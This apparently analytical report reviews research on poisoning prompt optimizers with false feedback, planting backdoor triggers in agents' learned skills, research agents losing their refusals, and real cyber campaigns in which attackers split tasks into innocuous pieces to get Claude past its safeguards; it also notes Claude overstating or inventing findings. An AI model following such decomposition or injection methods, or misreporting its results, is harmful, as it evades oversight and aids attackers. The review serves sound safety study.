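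With a score for correctness, the same queries raised the attack success rate from 8% to 27%. Zhao and colleagues also used a scorer from a different project because it separated helpfulness from harmlessness more strictly, and it led to a rise of 0.16. The attacker did not control any of these scores.

They attribute this to the ordinary helpfulness score also reflecting harmlessness. If so, refusing a dangerous request could still earn a decent helpfulness score, but would probably score poorly on correctness alone. GPT-4.1's safety training may have contributed to the cautious prompts, but it can't have been enough by itself, because the same model revised the prompts in the correctness run.

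A company could therefore weaken its chatbot by choosing a reasonable-sounding score. But this test was extreme because every training query was harmful. Zhao and colleagues didn't try the correctness score on the mostly harmless requests a real company would receive.

Controlling the score gave the attacker much more power. In this run the optimizer still had instructions to maximize helpfulness, but the score it received measured harm, and the ASR reached 54%. It reached 53% with Trace, which *Trace is the Next AutoDiff* describes as an optimizer that also uses records of how a program ran. With GPT-5.1 in place of GPT-4.1, the ASR rose from about 1% to 24%. The harm score seems to have come from the same classifier that measured the ASR, since the two had the same starting values. Some of the rise may therefore come from answers that the classifier wrongly marked as harmful.

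Wrong feedback doesn't always do damage. In *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave a TextGrad-style optimizer wrong answers to science, logic and arithmetic questions and found no significant fall in accuracy. They think these optimizers mostly learn general advice, such as how to format an answer, and rarely learn from particular questions. Advice to refuse less often is also general, which may be why the harm score was so effective.

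### False feedback and boundary markers

An attacker without access to the score can put false feedback in the queries, with scores that make harmful answers look successful. The optimizer treats these scores as real. The attacker needs to know roughly which requests get harmful answers, and can learn this by trying requests on the public chatbot.

False feedback raised the attack success rate (ASR) from 7% to 30%, which is 25 percentage points above the clean run's highest ASR of 5%. With the correctness score, it raised the ASR by 29 points, from 27% to 56%. Adding the separate effects of the correctness score and the false feedback would give 52%, close to the actual 56%, although Zhao and colleagues call the combination a strong compounding effect.

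In a more realistic run, nine tenths of the queries came from a different, mostly harmless collection, and the ASR still rose by 0.10. This run has no clean version for comparison. The optimizer in the all-harmful run had become more cautious after processing harmful requests, but a smaller share of the queries were harmful here, so the ASR might have risen somewhat even without false feedback.

As a defense, the company's software can put a marker at the beginning and end of every query so that the optimizer can distinguish the customer's text from the real score. Nobody has to read or filter the queries. The markers cut the rise from 0.23 to 0.07 without lowering the chatbot's helpfulness scores. The attack still added about 10 points compared with the clean run, so the markers removed about 60% of its effect.

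Zhao and colleagues didn't test an attacker who knew about the markers and adapted to them. Markers also can't help when the attacker controls the score. For that problem, the researchers suggested using several independent scores and flagging large disagreements between them, but they left this for future work.

### The worst of 50 steps

Using the worst step is cautious, because a company could stop optimizing at any point. But it also makes attacks look stronger than they typically are, and chance alone can produce a rise. If the true rate stayed at 7%, the highest of 50 independent measurements on 300 requests would be about 10%. The steps reused the same requests, so the effect of chance was probably smaller than that. Chance can't explain a rise of 0.23 or 0.48, but it could explain part of the 0.07 rise that remained with the markers.

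The mean scores suggest that some of the peaks were brief. In the run with the harm score, the ASR peaked at 0.54, but the mean was 0.18. With Trace, the peak was 0.53 and the mean was 0.08, the same as at the start. The paper doesn't explain exactly how these means were calculated. If they cover all the steps, the typical prompt was much less harmful than the worst one.

However, a company wouldn't pick an optimization step at random. If it kept the prompt with the highest score and an attacker controlled the score, it would tend to keep one of the most harmful prompts. If the attacker instead put false feedback in the queries, the company's real score would be unaltered, so selecting prompts by that score might reject the harmful ones. Zhao and colleagues didn't test this.

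They also report the share of steps on which the ASR rose from the step before, but this is a poor measure of vulnerability. The share was 0.49 in the clean run and 0.44 under false feedback, even though the false feedback made the chatbot far more vulnerable. The difference amounts to two or three steps, so it is probably noise. The share was also 0.44 with the boundary markers, although they halved the peak ASR. The measure ignores the size of each rise, so one large jump followed by many small falls would give a low figure.

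A bigger weakness is that Zhao and colleagues ran each experiment only once. Melcer and colleagues ran many of theirs 30 times and still reported high variance. The large effect of a corrupted score is fairly believable because it appeared with two optimizers and two models. The false-feedback results come from GPT-4.1 and TextGrad alone, and the smaller differences among them might not appear again in a second run.

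### Would the company notice?

The mean helpfulness score was 0.61 in the clean run and 0.57 under false feedback. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a drop like this could alert a company to an attack, but the company might have no clean run to compare with.

Reading the finished prompt would probably work better. The most harmful prompt from the harm-score run told the model to ignore its safety rules, which a reviewer should catch. The one from the false-feedback run emphasized fulfilling requests and minimizing refusals, and a company whose customers complain about needless refusals might approve it.

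*Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) provides some evidence that this kind of review can work. Biddulph and Carroll ran GEPA on tasks with deliberately flawed scores, including one that rewarded a chatbot for agreeing with delusional ideas when the user trusted AI. Prompts that often caused the bad behavior usually described it in plain language, and removing those passages reduced the behavior. But in most of the experiments they explicitly asked the optimizer to look for ways to exploit the score, which may have made the prompts easier to read. In rare cases, a prompt caused the behavior indirectly.

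### Who gains

The damage ends up in the system prompt, which applies to every user. A beginner could type a plainly harmful request and get an answer without knowing that anyone had tampered with the chatbot.

The person who plants the false feedback gains less, because they already know which requests get harmful answers and could use that knowledge directly, or turn to an uncensored model. The attack makes more sense for someone who wants to embarrass the company, or perhaps to make a chatbot with access to private data less careful.

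The attack also depends on a company using queries that nobody has reviewed and releasing the new prompt without a safety test. Zhao and colleagues argue that companies may leave customers' requests unread for privacy reasons. Their evidence comes from their own experiments, and they don't report a real incident.

### Shared prompts and self-improving agents

Liao and colleagues studied a system in which several organizations use TextGrad to improve a shared prompt while keeping their data private. Each organization sends its revised prompt to a server, which merges the revisions. When one of three participants was malicious, accuracy fell by 3 to 63 percentage points in all 15 combinations of model and task. Four existing detectors gave inconsistent protection. A new merging method, which checks the prompt against the original task description, cut the average loss from about 22 points to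 about 6. The attack caused wrong answers to math, logic and medical questions rather than help with dangerous requests, and the researchers didn't target any deployed system.

Some agents improve by writing reusable instructions, called skills, based on tasks they have completed. *When Experience Becomes a Backdoor* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that an outsider could plant a hidden rule in these skills just by submitting tasks. The rule takes effect only when a later task contains a particular trigger. After 20 poisoned tasks, agents carried out the attacker's chosen action on an average of 79.6% of tasks with the trigger. Accuracy on ordinary tasks fell by only 1.1 points, so a company that checked only performance would probably miss the attack.

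The rule is useful only to people who know the trigger, so this attacker gains something other users don't. But Lin and colleagues assume that the attacker knows how the agent improves itself and can supply reference answers along with the tasks, which many customers couldn't do.

An optimizer also produced the attack. A version based on TextGrad, which revised the poisoned tasks according to whether the whole attack had worked, averaged only 27.8%. The stronger version also kept a record of failed revisions and tracked whether the agent had written the rule down, loaded it and followed it. Boundary markers would probably do little against either version, because the agent learns the rule from its own work, so the attack doesn't depend on the agent mistaking a customer's text for a score.

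Checking that the agent solved each task correctly may not help much either. *SkillPoison* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports an attack success rate of 95.71%, even though every poisoned experience was correct and passed verification. *OEP* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack using solutions that work in one case but mislead the agent when it turns them into general rules, which succeeded more than half the time against GPT-4o agents. The figures come from different tests, so they can't show which attack is more dangerous.

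Self-improving agents can also become less safe without an attacker. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) found that safety training could weaken as agents accumulated memories, and that self-improvement caused problems even in agents based on top models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro. A company that finds an unsafe rule in its agent's memory therefore can't assume somebody planted it.

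## Research agents that turn a refused question into a report

An agent can also become less cautious during a single task, even if it has no memory to corrupt and no outsider is involved. The clearest evidence comes from research agents, which take a question, read many web pages and write a report. One such product may rewrite the question, plan the work and generate its own searches, functions that earlier sections treated separately.

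### From question to report

A typical research agent starts by clarifying or rewriting the question. It then drafts a plan that divides the subject into parts, searches for material on each part, reads the pages it finds and writes the report. The middle steps often repeat, since one page may raise a question that needs another search.

ChatGPT's deep research uses clarifying questions to collect the user's preferences, goals and constraints, then sends a rewritten prompt to a separate research model. According to OpenAI's developer guide, that model starts work on whatever it receives without requesting missing information, so the quality of the prompt matters a good deal.

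A sample request from OpenAI shows the kind of prompt the research model is meant to receive. It asks about the economic impact of semaglutide, a diabetes and weight-loss drug, on health systems, and gives instructions such as "include specific figures". A rewriter that added similar instructions to a vague harmful question would be requesting the details that make an answer useful.

The research can take tens of minutes and draw on hundreds of sources. The output for developers lists the agent's searches and the pages it opened, so they can check these as well as the report.

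### How the purpose can disappear

Suppose someone wants to enter supermarket tomatoes in a village show, claim to have grown them, and avoid getting caught. A chatbot might decline to help. A research agent could process the same request like this:

| Step | What the agent produces or reads | Is the cheating still visible? |
|---|---|---|
| Clarify | Questions about the variety and the date of the show | Yes |
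| Rewrite | A request for a report on how shop-bought and home-grown tomatoes differ, and how judges assess them | No |
| Plan | Three topics: judging standards, commercial varieties, signs of cold storage | No |
| Search | Short queries on each topic | No |
| Read | Advice for honest growers and judges | No |
| Draft | A report on what judges notice | No |

The cheat ends up with a list of things to hide, although every step after the first looks innocent.

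Even if a more careful rewriter kept the purpose, a later step could lose it. The plan might split the request into harmless parts, and a search query is usually too short to include a motive. By the drafting stage, the purpose may be one sentence about cheating among thousands of words of gardening advice. A single model that does all the work usually still has the original request in its context, but if separate models search and write, some of them may never receive it.

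Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, measured how much the requested action affects whether an agent opens a web page. They divided 147 harmful requests into a topic, an action and a phrase asking for detail, then neutralized or removed each part while keeping the web address the same. In seven small open models, neutralizing the action changed the rate of opening the page by an average of 19 percentage points, compared with 8 points for the topic. The action had a larger effect in GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, ranging from 23 to 51 points.

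A plan that keeps the topic but drops the action would therefore remove the part of the request most likely to make the agent hold back. But the researchers changed the requests on purpose and didn't measure how often real agents' plans drop the action.

### Six models, alone and as agents

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Research Brings Deeper Harm*, tested whether models that refuse harmful questions still refuse them inside a research agent. They put 313 questions from StrongREJECT, a public collection of questions that models should refuse, directly to six open models. They then gave the same questions, with the wording unchanged, to WebThinker, an open-source academic research agent, running on each model.

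In this table, the first figure in each cell is for the model alone and the second is for the agent:

| Model | Reports, out of 313 | Judge's compliance score | DeepREJECT score, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 1 → 270 | 0.10 → 0.42 | 1.61 → 2.31 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2 → 164 | 0.11 → 0.20 | 1.53 → 2.13 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2 → 50 | 0.02 → 0.43 | 0.77 → 1.99 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2 → 267 | 0.08 → 0.10 | 1.50 → 1.82 |
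| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 → 153 | 0.10 → 0.32 | 1.59 → 1.73 |
| DeepResearcher-7B | 1 → 159 | 0.11 → 0.22 | 1.50 → 1.87 |

The six models wrote nine reports in total when used alone. When run as research agents, they wrote 1,063 reports in 1,878 attempts, without anyone trying to trick them. Chen and colleagues count a missing report as a refusal. By that measure, running the model as an agent cut refusals from 312 to 43 for QwQ-32B, but only from 311 to 263 for DeepSeek-R1.

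In one example, QwQ-32B refused to help someone mislead a doctor into prescribing a controlled drug and suggested seeking support instead. But the agent running on the same model wrote a detailed report about the relevant medical condition. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the report didn't explicitly break legal or ethical norms, but point out that a dishonest patient could use it.

Deliberately altering the plan or the framing of the question raised harm scores further for most models. Altering the plan added roughly 0.2 to 0.3 points, according to the project page for *Deep Research Brings Deeper Harm*, though individual increases ranged from zero to 0.37.

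### The DeepREJECT score

Chen and colleagues designed DeepREJECT to score long reports:

score = R × W × (0.65 × K + 0.35 × F)

R is 1 if the system answers and 0 if it refuses or produces no report. W is the danger of the question, from 0 to 5. K is the value of the knowledge in the answer and F is how far the answer serves the harmful purpose, both from 0 to 1. The score therefore runs from 0 to 5. A fairly dangerous question (W = 4) with a moderately useful answer (K = 0.5, F = 0.6) would score 2.14, close to the averages for several agents.

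The researchers wanted a new score, DeepREJECT, because StrongREJECT's scoring method barely distinguished QwQ-32B (0.00 out of 1) from its agent (0.08). They concluded that the older method underrated long, informative reports. But the reports might have been less harmful than they looked, in which case DeepREJECT would overstate the harm.

*SciHazard* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) compared both methods with expert ratings of answers to 173 dangerous science questions. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, DeepREJECT scored 0.41 or 0.44, depending on the judge model, and StrongREJECT scored 0.28 or 0.21. DeepREJECT was closer to the experts but still often disagreed with them. Li and colleagues' own method scored 0.77, but it had an advantage because they used its formula to combine the experts' ratings.

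### Reports are not the same as harmful answers

The jump from nine reports to 1,063 overstates the change in the models' behavior. If a model refused 312 of 313 questions, its average DeepREJECT score could be at most 5/313, or about 0.02. QwQ-32B on its own averaged 1.61, so the models must have answered other questions in a form that didn't count as a report.

The judge's scores are a better guide to refusals. If they represent the share of answers that complied, the models working alone refused about 90% or more of the questions, which supports the general claim that they refused most of them.

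The same scores make the agents look less alarming. DeepSeek-R1's score of 0.43 can't cover all 313 questions, because that would mean about 135 harmful answers, and the agent wrote only 50 reports. The agents' scores therefore probably cover only the questions that produced reports. If so, the number of compliant answers rose from about 31 to 113 for QwQ-32B, from 31 to 49 for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 6 to roughly 20 for DeepSeek-R1, and hardly changed for the other three models. Qwen2.5-72B wrote 267 reports as an agent, but the judge found that only about 27 complied with the harmful request.

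This is a reconstruction from published averages, and the judge was a model that could have misread long reports. But it suggests that many of the reports discussed a forbidden subject without giving the user what they asked for.

Chen and colleagues also ran two of the models on 789 medical questions, which a model had selected as the most harmful in a larger collection. Neither model refused many of them when run alone. The judge's compliance score fell from 0.77 to 0.64 when QwQ-32B ran as an agent, and from 0.80 to 0.62 for DeepResearcher-7B. The agents wrote 579 and 582 reports respectively. The average DeepREJECT score rose from 2.03 to 2.21 for QwQ-32B but fell from 2.15 to 2.02 for DeepResearcher-7B. These questions therefore provide little evidence that the agent overcame refusals.

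### Tests of newer agents

A July 2026 study by Li and colleagues includes commercial products. They wrote 2,400 hazardous questions in 12 fields, from chemistry to law, plus 600 legitimate questions with similar vocabulary. Their harm score multiplies the danger of the question by a rating of the answer, which depends on how complete the instructions are and how hard the information would be to find elsewhere. A refusal scores zero.

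With one exception, the published figures fit the report's earlier formula for expected harm, p × q, where p is the share of questions answered and q is the average harm of the answers on a scale up to 5.

| System | Answered (p) | Harm per answer (q) | Harm per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17.8% | 3.37 | 0.60 |
| o3 Deep Research | 55.0% | 2.93 | 1.60 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42.0% | 2.33 | 0.97 |
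| Gemini Deep Research | 36.9% | 3.01 | 1.86 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46.3% | 2.90 | 1.33 |
| DeepSeek-R1 in WebThinker | 87.9% | 2.87 | 2.52 |
| DeepSeek-R1 in DeerFlow | 74.2% | 2.19 | 1.63 |
| o3-mini | 26.8% | 2.69 | 0.72 |
| o3-mini in WebThinker | 58.3% | 2.38 | 1.39 |
| o3-mini in DeerFlow | 65.8% | 2.37 | 1.56 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 35.1% | 2.80 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3.5-35B in WebThinker | 40.8% | 2.77 | 1.12 |
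| Qwen3.5-35B in DeerFlow | 47.5% | 1.43 | 0.66 |

DeerFlow is another open research agent. In seven of the eight comparisons, the agent answered more questions than the model alone, but its answers were less harmful on average. The extra harm came mostly from the agent answering questions that the model alone refused. The lower average may not mean that agents gave less harmful answers to the same questions, because the two averages cover different sets of questions.

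Gemini Deep Research was the exception, with slightly more refusals and more harmful answers. But its figures are inconsistent. Multiplying 36.9% by 3.01 gives 1.11, well below the 1.86 that Li and colleagues report. Using 1.11 would lower their headline finding, that agents scored 32% higher than standard models, to 25%. The two groups also contain different models, so the paired comparisons are more informative.

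The absolute scores also have a smaller problem. The published score for o3 Deep Research is 2.93, but the formula allows a maximum of 2.85 per answer given its reported average ratings. The refusal rates are more reliable, because the method for detecting refusals matched human labels on 498 of 500 test answers.

The fall in o3's refusals, from 82.2% to 45.0%, is therefore the strongest evidence that the problem extends beyond academic agents. One benefit was that the research version refused none of the legitimate questions, whereas o3 alone refused 16.8%. If Li and colleagues used the research model through OpenAI's API, which leaves out ChatGPT's rewriting step, the rewriter can't have caused the change.

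The agent running DeepSeek-R1 produced the fewest reports in Chen and colleagues' tests, 50 for 313 questions, but the same agent and model answered 87.9% of the questions in Li and colleagues' tests. The wording of the questions may explain much of the difference. StrongREJECT's questions are often openly criminal, whereas some in *SciHazard* sound like ordinary technical problems.

### What reading a page does

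Part of the loss of caution happens without any planning. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (*Relevance as a Vulnerability*, 2026) gave eight open models 320 harmful requests and chose the web pages for them, so the models had nothing to plan or search for. The share of harmful answers rose from 28.7% without a page to 47.1% when the model fetched a relevant page first.

Several variations help explain the increase. These are the average harm scores, on a scale from 1 to 5:

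| Condition | Average harm |
|---|---|
| No page | 1.80 |
| Model fetches a relevant page for the harmful request | 2.66 |
| Same text pasted into the prompt | 2.47 |
| Model fetches the page for a harmless request, then gets the harmful one | 2.44 |
| Model fetches a page on an unrelated subject | 1.72 |

Pasting in the text produced more than three quarters of the increase, so exposure to relevant material mattered more than using a tool. Fetching the page in response to the harmful request added a little more. The researchers suggest that a model is less likely to refuse once it has started acting on a request.

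Even pages that warned against the harmful act raised the average score, from 1.80 to 2.25. In one case, a page about evacuating a building led a model to write a threat it had otherwise refused to write. These pages often lacked the harmful details, so the model must have supplied them from its training. The pages seem to have introduced the subject and weakened the refusal.

The effect was much smaller in some commercial models. Warning pages raised the scores of GPT-4, o4-mini and a Claude Sonnet model by less than 0.1, compared with 0.45 for the open models. The scores of two Gemini models rose by 0.39 and 0.61, closer to the open models.

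In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal and colleagues also tested whether models would try to fetch pages without being given a web address. Six of seven small open models made up an address and tried to fetch it for 16% to 58% of harmful requests. In the main experiment, which supplied the address, about a third of the fetches came with a written refusal. An agent that refuses in its text may therefore still be working on the request.

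### OpenAI's own tests

OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) covers the version of deep research that the company launched that February, built on an early version of o3. OpenAI gave it extra safety training for browsing and added a blocklist, filters on the output, and monitoring for abuse. WebThinker had none of this product-level protection in the basic comparison. The share of safe answers was as follows:

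| Test | GPT-4o | o1 | Deep research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard forbidden requests | 98% | 99% | 97% |
| Known jailbreaks, from StrongREJECT | 89% | 99% | 93% |
| Hardest cases from red teaming of o3-mini | 47% | 62% | 50% |
| Risky advice, such as planning an attack | 40% | 68% | 67% |

The research product was about as safe as o1 and GPT-4o on the first test, and fell between them on the next two. On risky advice, it was about as safe as o1 and much safer than GPT-4o. These results are far from the collapse in refusals that report counts suggest for WebThinker. But the table doesn't include the early version of o3 without research tools. In the uplift formula's terms, OpenAI published M(R(x)) but not M(x), so the table doesn't show how much safety the model lost by becoming an agent.

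Red teamers also compared conversations about risky advice, with browsing on for every model. They judged deep research safer than GPT-4o about 59% of the time, but safer than o3-mini only 45%. Some got past deep research's refusals with role-playing, euphemisms and disguised text. One used it to find the social media and communication channels of a group with a history of promoting violence.

Safety training made the most difference on biological weapons. A version of the model without this training scored above 20% on every stage of a test about creating biological threats. The launched version reliably refused and scored zero on the steps needed for physical success. Later results from Li and colleagues suggest that this protection didn't extend to a wider range of hazardous science questions, although they may have tested the model without all of ChatGPT's filters.

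Checks at several stages may help, including a review of the agent's plan before it searches. The framework in *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* (2025) also vets sources before the agent writes its report. Its acknowledged weaknesses include missing new kinds of harm and blocking harmless material.

### Compared with a person and a search engine

Research agents mostly read public web pages, so a fair test of uplift would include a group of people given the same questions and enough time with an ordinary search engine. None of these studies included such a group. They compared an agent with a model that often refused, which sets the baseline close to zero.

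The closest substitute is the "net-new risk" part of Li and colleagues' harm score. Their system picks out up to ten technical claims in an answer, searches the web for each, and rates how hard it would be to find and combine the information. A rating of 1 means common knowledge, 2 means easy to find online, 3 means an attacker would have needed relevant training and days of work, and 4 means extremely hard to find.

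o3 averaged 2.05 alone and 1.92 as a research agent, while Gemini's average rose from 1.66 to 2.03. None of the nine agents averaged much above 2, so a typical answer mainly saved the user some searching. But an average of 2 could include a few answers rated 3 or 4, and those would matter most for serious harm. A model assigned the ratings, and its agreement with experts on this part of the score was 0.74.

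In OpenAI's tests of hacking puzzles, deep research with browsing solved 56.8% of college-level puzzles on a single attempt. The figure fell to 39% after OpenAI removed attempts in which the model had found hints or solutions online, and the remaining difference from the version without browsing was within the margin of error. OpenAI treated these hints and solutions as contamination because they inflated its measure of the model's skill. A published solution would help an attacker, who could also find it with a search engine. Browsing made little difference on questions about fixing faulty laboratory procedures, where the launched version scored 28% with it and 27% without.

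The comparison with search is less reassuring when the harm comes from combining scattered facts. OpenAI used the example of personal information, where a home address, a daily routine and a list of relatives may each be public but become more dangerous in one file. A stalker could find the same facts with a search engine, but might give up before finding them all. Deep research correctly answered 86% of a set of factual questions about people, compared with 55% for o1. Its safeguards raised the share of prompts on which it followed OpenAI's privacy rules from 78% to 98% in one test and from 69% to 96% in another.

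## AI planners in real cyber operations

An agent with hacking tools can carry out a plan itself, whereas a research agent gives its user a report to act on. The number of intrusions an attacker achieves is the number of targets they try multiplied by their success rate. A beginner's success rate may be close to zero, so a planner has to raise it before trying more targets helps. A skilled attacker can already break into some targets and may gain most from a planner that lets them try more.

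### The November 2025 espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions.

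The group built software around Claude that divided each attack into small technical tasks and gave them to separate instances of the model. Each task looked harmless by itself, much as the steps of a research agent's plan can look harmless when they don't state the plan's purpose. The software also combined the results and tracked each attack's progress. The sustained activity eventually revealed the campaign.

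Anthropic estimates that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets, approved the move from finding weaknesses to exploiting them, authorized the use of stolen login details, and decided which data to take and keep. In one example, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours breaking into a network, and the operator spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours extracting and sorting data, and the operator spent 5 to 20 minutes.

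If an AI works on a task for A minutes and the task needs H minutes of a person's time, one person can keep about A/H tasks going at once. The two examples give figures between 18 and 30, which would be a large increase in n. But Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting login details that didn't work. If a four-hour task needs ten minutes of a person's time and checking for such errors adds another 30, the operator could handle only 6 of these tasks at once instead of 24. A beginner who couldn't tell a real finding from an invented one would probably lose even more time.

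The operators wanted access to particular organizations and their data. The planner sequenced the tasks, ran work in parallel and kept records. Most of the rest came from existing tools, overwhelmingly open-source programs that security testers already use. A large enough team could probably have run the same attacks by hand. Anthropic calls the group well resourced and professionally coordinated, so the campaign is evidence that a planner can help skilled people do more. The company also predicted that less experienced groups could run similar attacks, but this campaign didn't test that.

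### Disputes about the evidence

Critics complained that Anthropic's November report contained no IP addresses, domain names, file fingerprints or log extracts. Security companies usually publish such details so other organizations can search their own networks for the same attacker. Anthropic had notified affected organizations and shared information with authorities and industry partners, but the public could not verify its account.

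Those details would have helped confirm the intrusions, but they wouldn't have shown how autonomous the work was. A command looks much the same to the victim whether a person or an agent sent it. The best evidence is in Anthropic's logs, which recorded several operations per second at peak times, faster than anyone could have typed instructions. But the group's software was sending the requests, so the speed alone doesn't show how many of the important choices Claude made.

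The 80% to 90% figure is also hard to interpret. In the two timed examples, the operator accounts for only about 3% to 5% of the total time, well below the 10% to 20% of effort that Anthropic attributes to people. Anthropic's estimate may include other work, but the company doesn't explain how it measured effort or whether it counted the time spent building the software. Its description of an attack "largely executed without human intervention" seems fair for the individual steps but is misleading about the decisions, because people approved each escalation.

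Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) lists technical indicators for several attackers. This partly addresses the complaint for newer cases, but the November campaign is as hard to check as before.

### People who apparently couldn't do the work alone

Three months before the espionage report, Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) described people who seemed to depend on Claude for basic technical work. It also described an extortionist who let Claude Code make many of the decisions.

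| Operator | What they wanted | What Claude added | What they could get elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware seller in the UK | Ransomware to sell to other criminals | Working code for encryption and avoiding detection | Ransomware made by other criminals |
| North Korean remote workers | Programming jobs at foreign companies | Job applications, code and workplace messages | Technical training, tutorials and translation tools |
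| Extortionist | Stolen data to use for blackmail | Choices about methods, data and ransom demands, as well as the hacking itself | Open-source hacking tools |

The ransomware seller charged $400 to $1,200 for packages that Anthropic judged the seller couldn't have written without Claude. Anthropic doesn't say how many sales or victims there were. If the ransomware worked, its buyers also benefited, without having to use AI themselves.

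The North Korean workers apparently couldn't write basic code or communicate professionally in English without help. Anthropic inferred this partly from the elementary questions they asked, which is reasonable evidence, although nobody tested what they could do without Claude. About 80% of their Claude use was consistent with already having a job. Earlier workers in such schemes had needed years of training, so AI may have removed a limit on how many people the regime could place.

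In both cases the gain came mainly from the model's knowledge of programming. The users asked for help one step at a time, and Anthropic doesn't describe a planner that broke a broad goal into tasks. Both cases are good examples of uplift from the target model (M in the earlier formula), but weak evidence about what a planner adds.

The extortionist's case is better evidence about planning. The extortionist used Claude Code to help decide how to enter networks, which data to take and how much money to demand. The campaign may have affected at least 17 organizations in a month, with demands ranging from $75,000 to more than $500,000. But the extortionist had given Claude a written guide to their preferred methods, so they were probably not a complete beginner.

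Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told The Verge that one person could now do what might once have taken a team. In the remarks quoted by OODAloop, Klein was describing what a "sophisticated actor" could do, which suggests that AI multiplies skills the attacker already has.

The August report also includes people who clearly had skills of their own. A Chinese attacker used Claude for nine months against Vietnamese targets, for advice and programming across 12 of the 14 categories in a standard catalogue of attackers' methods. A Russian-speaking developer knew the inner workings of Windows well but relied heavily on Claude to write malware. Samples of the malware appeared on VirusTotal, a public malware-scanning service, within two hours of Claude generating the code.

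### A detailed plan in unskilled hands

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, reported the clearest case of a weak attacker following AI-written plans. *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* describes a Russian-speaking individual or small group that broke into more than 600 FortiGate devices, which protect company networks, in more than 55 countries between January 11 and February 18, 2026. AWS rated the attacker's own skill as low to medium.

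The plans contained step-by-step instructions, time estimates, expected success rates and tasks in order of priority. In one instance, the attacker gave a model a full description of a victim's internal network and asked how to reach more systems on it. The commands were technically accurate, but when a network didn't match the plan, the attacker couldn't fix a failed attack or invent another approach, so they moved on to easier targets.

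The attacker wanted access to as many networks as possible, and used AI to produce plans and so many scripts that they looked like the work of a whole development team. The attacker did much of the hacking with well-known open-source programs, and got in through exposed login pages and weak passwords, without exploiting any flaw in the FortiGate devices. A patient person could have found the same openings with existing tools, though probably not in so many places in five weeks.

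This case complicates the split between n and s. The beginner's chance of success was close to zero against a well-protected network but much higher against a poorly protected one. AI let the attacker try enough networks to find the poorly protected ones. AWS reports that the attacker took complete databases of login details from multiple organizations and targeted their backups, a common step before a ransomware attack. A planner can therefore help an unskilled person do serious damage even if it doesn't help them beat good defenses.

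The evidence is unusually good because the attacker left plans, source code and notes on a publicly accessible server. The notes recorded repeated failures, which the attacker had little reason to invent. They also let AWS study the operation without relying on an AI company's logs.

### How planners spread during 2026

According to Anthropic, the methods of the November campaign had spread to lone individuals, criminal groups and other state-linked operations by September 2026. The group behind that campaign had to build its own software, which was one of the main skills the operation required. Attackers no longer need that skill because they can download agent frameworks that do much of the same work, as several did.

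Anthropic's cases from December 2025 to August 2026 include these four:

| Operator | What they wanted | What AI added | What existing tools and knowledge supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian espionage group | Government, military and diplomatic information, mostly related to Ukraine | Agents that ran phishing campaigns and revised malware after security products detected it | Custom malware and open-source software |
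| Suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters extortion group | Data to sell or use for blackmail | Analysis of unfamiliar systems, new scripts and bulk data theft | Stolen login details and scanning tools |
| Chinese-speaking group, probably in Hunan | Unknown software flaws and information on foreign governments | Teams of agents that worked in parallel and around the clock | Program-analysis tools and the members' security training |
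| French-speaking activist working alone | Personal data on people linked to a political movement | Attack software, a searchable database and agents that checked one another's findings | A public agent framework and data from earlier breaches |

The activist targeted 42 organizations and got internal access to at least 14, or one third. The state group got into a handful of its targets, out of about 30. But the activist's targets included websites run by political parties and media outlets, which are probably easier to break into than the systems of the large technology companies and government agencies that the state group targeted.

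Anthropic presents this as AI turning a low-level activist into an advanced threat. But it has no measure of what the activist could do beforehand, and some of the other operators were not beginners. Two members of the Hunan group were undergraduates, but one had been an intern at a security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job. Another criminal, who attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days, had previously broken into hotel-booking and financial technology platforms.

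The ShinyHunters cases are better evidence that AI can supply knowledge attackers lack. The operators often didn't understand the systems they had entered and left the details to AI. In one attack, they went from a single stolen access token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. But they knew how to obtain stolen login details and turn data into money, and these skills may have been just as important.

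Anthropic concludes that intent now separates state groups from criminals more than sophistication does. The FortiGate attacker is a strong counterexample, because that person had the intent and the AI but still failed against well-protected systems. Anthropic's caveats also suggest that the claim is too broad, since people still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them, and in several of the most serious cases a person directed every step.

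The cases also can't show how often planners help beginners. Anthropic chose them because they were notable or new, so a beginner who tried an agent and failed would be unlikely to appear. Anthropic defines uplift much as this report does, but in a real attack nobody can observe the same operator working without AI.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported in February that attackers were getting faster at reconnaissance, deception and malware development. In the May edition, the group said it had for the first time found an attacker using a zero-day exploit (an attack on a flaw unknown to the software's maker) that it believed AI had helped develop. Criminals had planned to use the exploit on a large scale, but Google told the maker about the flaw, which may have stopped them.

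Google based its conclusion partly on the code's textbook style and an invented severity score. These clues are good evidence that a model wrote the script, but weaker evidence that it found the flaw. Google also argued that the flaw was a kind of logic error that language models find more easily than ordinary scanning tools do. The criminals wanted a way around a second login check, and AI apparently found the flaw, wrote the code, or both. The exploit still required valid login details.

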